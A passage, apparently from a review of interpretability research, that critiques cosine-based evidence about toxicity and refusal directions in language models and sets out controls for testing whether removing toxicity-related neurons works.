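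The result for the 500 neurons is the most relevant to toxicity, because those neurons would have ranked very high by AUROC, the measure AURA uses to rank neurons. The failure isn't universal, however. Galeone and colleagues found a single direction that both detected and controlled whether the model puts formatting marks around computer code, while none of 100 random directions had any effect.

They also measured the cosine between their word-based detection direction and a similar direction for refusing. It was nearly the same in the base model (0.1197) and the instruction-tuned one (0.1200). They interpret the small value as a stable sign that models detect such information and act on it separately.

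This part of the paper is unconvincing because the two directions have words in common. "I" counts in favour of both, "The" counts against both, and "It" counts in favour of one and against the other. If the vectors for all the words were perpendicular and equally long, this overlap alone would give a cosine of

(1/20 + 1/20 − 1/20) / √(0.4 × 0.5) = 0.11

The measured cosine of 0.12 may reflect little more than the choice of words. The match between the base and tuned models shows only that tuning hardly changed these words' rows in the vocabulary matrix. The failed interventions are much better evidence of the gap, and Galeone and colleagues warn that the cosine can't be used to predict whether a behaviour can be steered.

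### Controls for a sound test

A convincing test of whether removing a toxicity-related dimension works would include five controls:

- Random components. The researcher applies the same change to random neurons, heads or directions in the same layers, and makes sure that it alters the residual stream by a similar amount. One random set is not enough, because an unlucky choice can raise toxicity and flatter the real method. Galeone and colleagues used 100 random directions and ten built from irrelevant pairs of words.

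- Several strengths. Two methods can change places when their strengths change, so it is better to plot toxicity against damage over the whole range than to compare one setting of each. The range should include zero strength, with the intervention's code running but changing nothing, to catch side effects of the code itself.

- Held-out prompts. Researchers should choose neurons, layers and strengths on one set of prompts and report results on another. Suppose 20 settings all have a true toxic rate of 20%. On 1,199 prompts, the luckiest of them will appear about two percentage points better than it is, if their errors are independent. The held-out set should also include non-toxic prompts, other languages and hostile instructions.

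- Two graders with different training data. Perspective and Detoxify don't qualify as a pair, because both depend on Jigsaw's labels. People should also rate a sample of the outputs, including refusals. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend publishing the generated text with its scores and the date of grading, so that others can grade it again later.

- Capability tests. Besides perplexity on Wikipedia and standard exams, these should cover the fluency of the model's own text and its perplexity on harmless text in minority dialects. They should also include questions about abuse, sex, medicine and crime, where a model may need the very words that the intervention suppresses.
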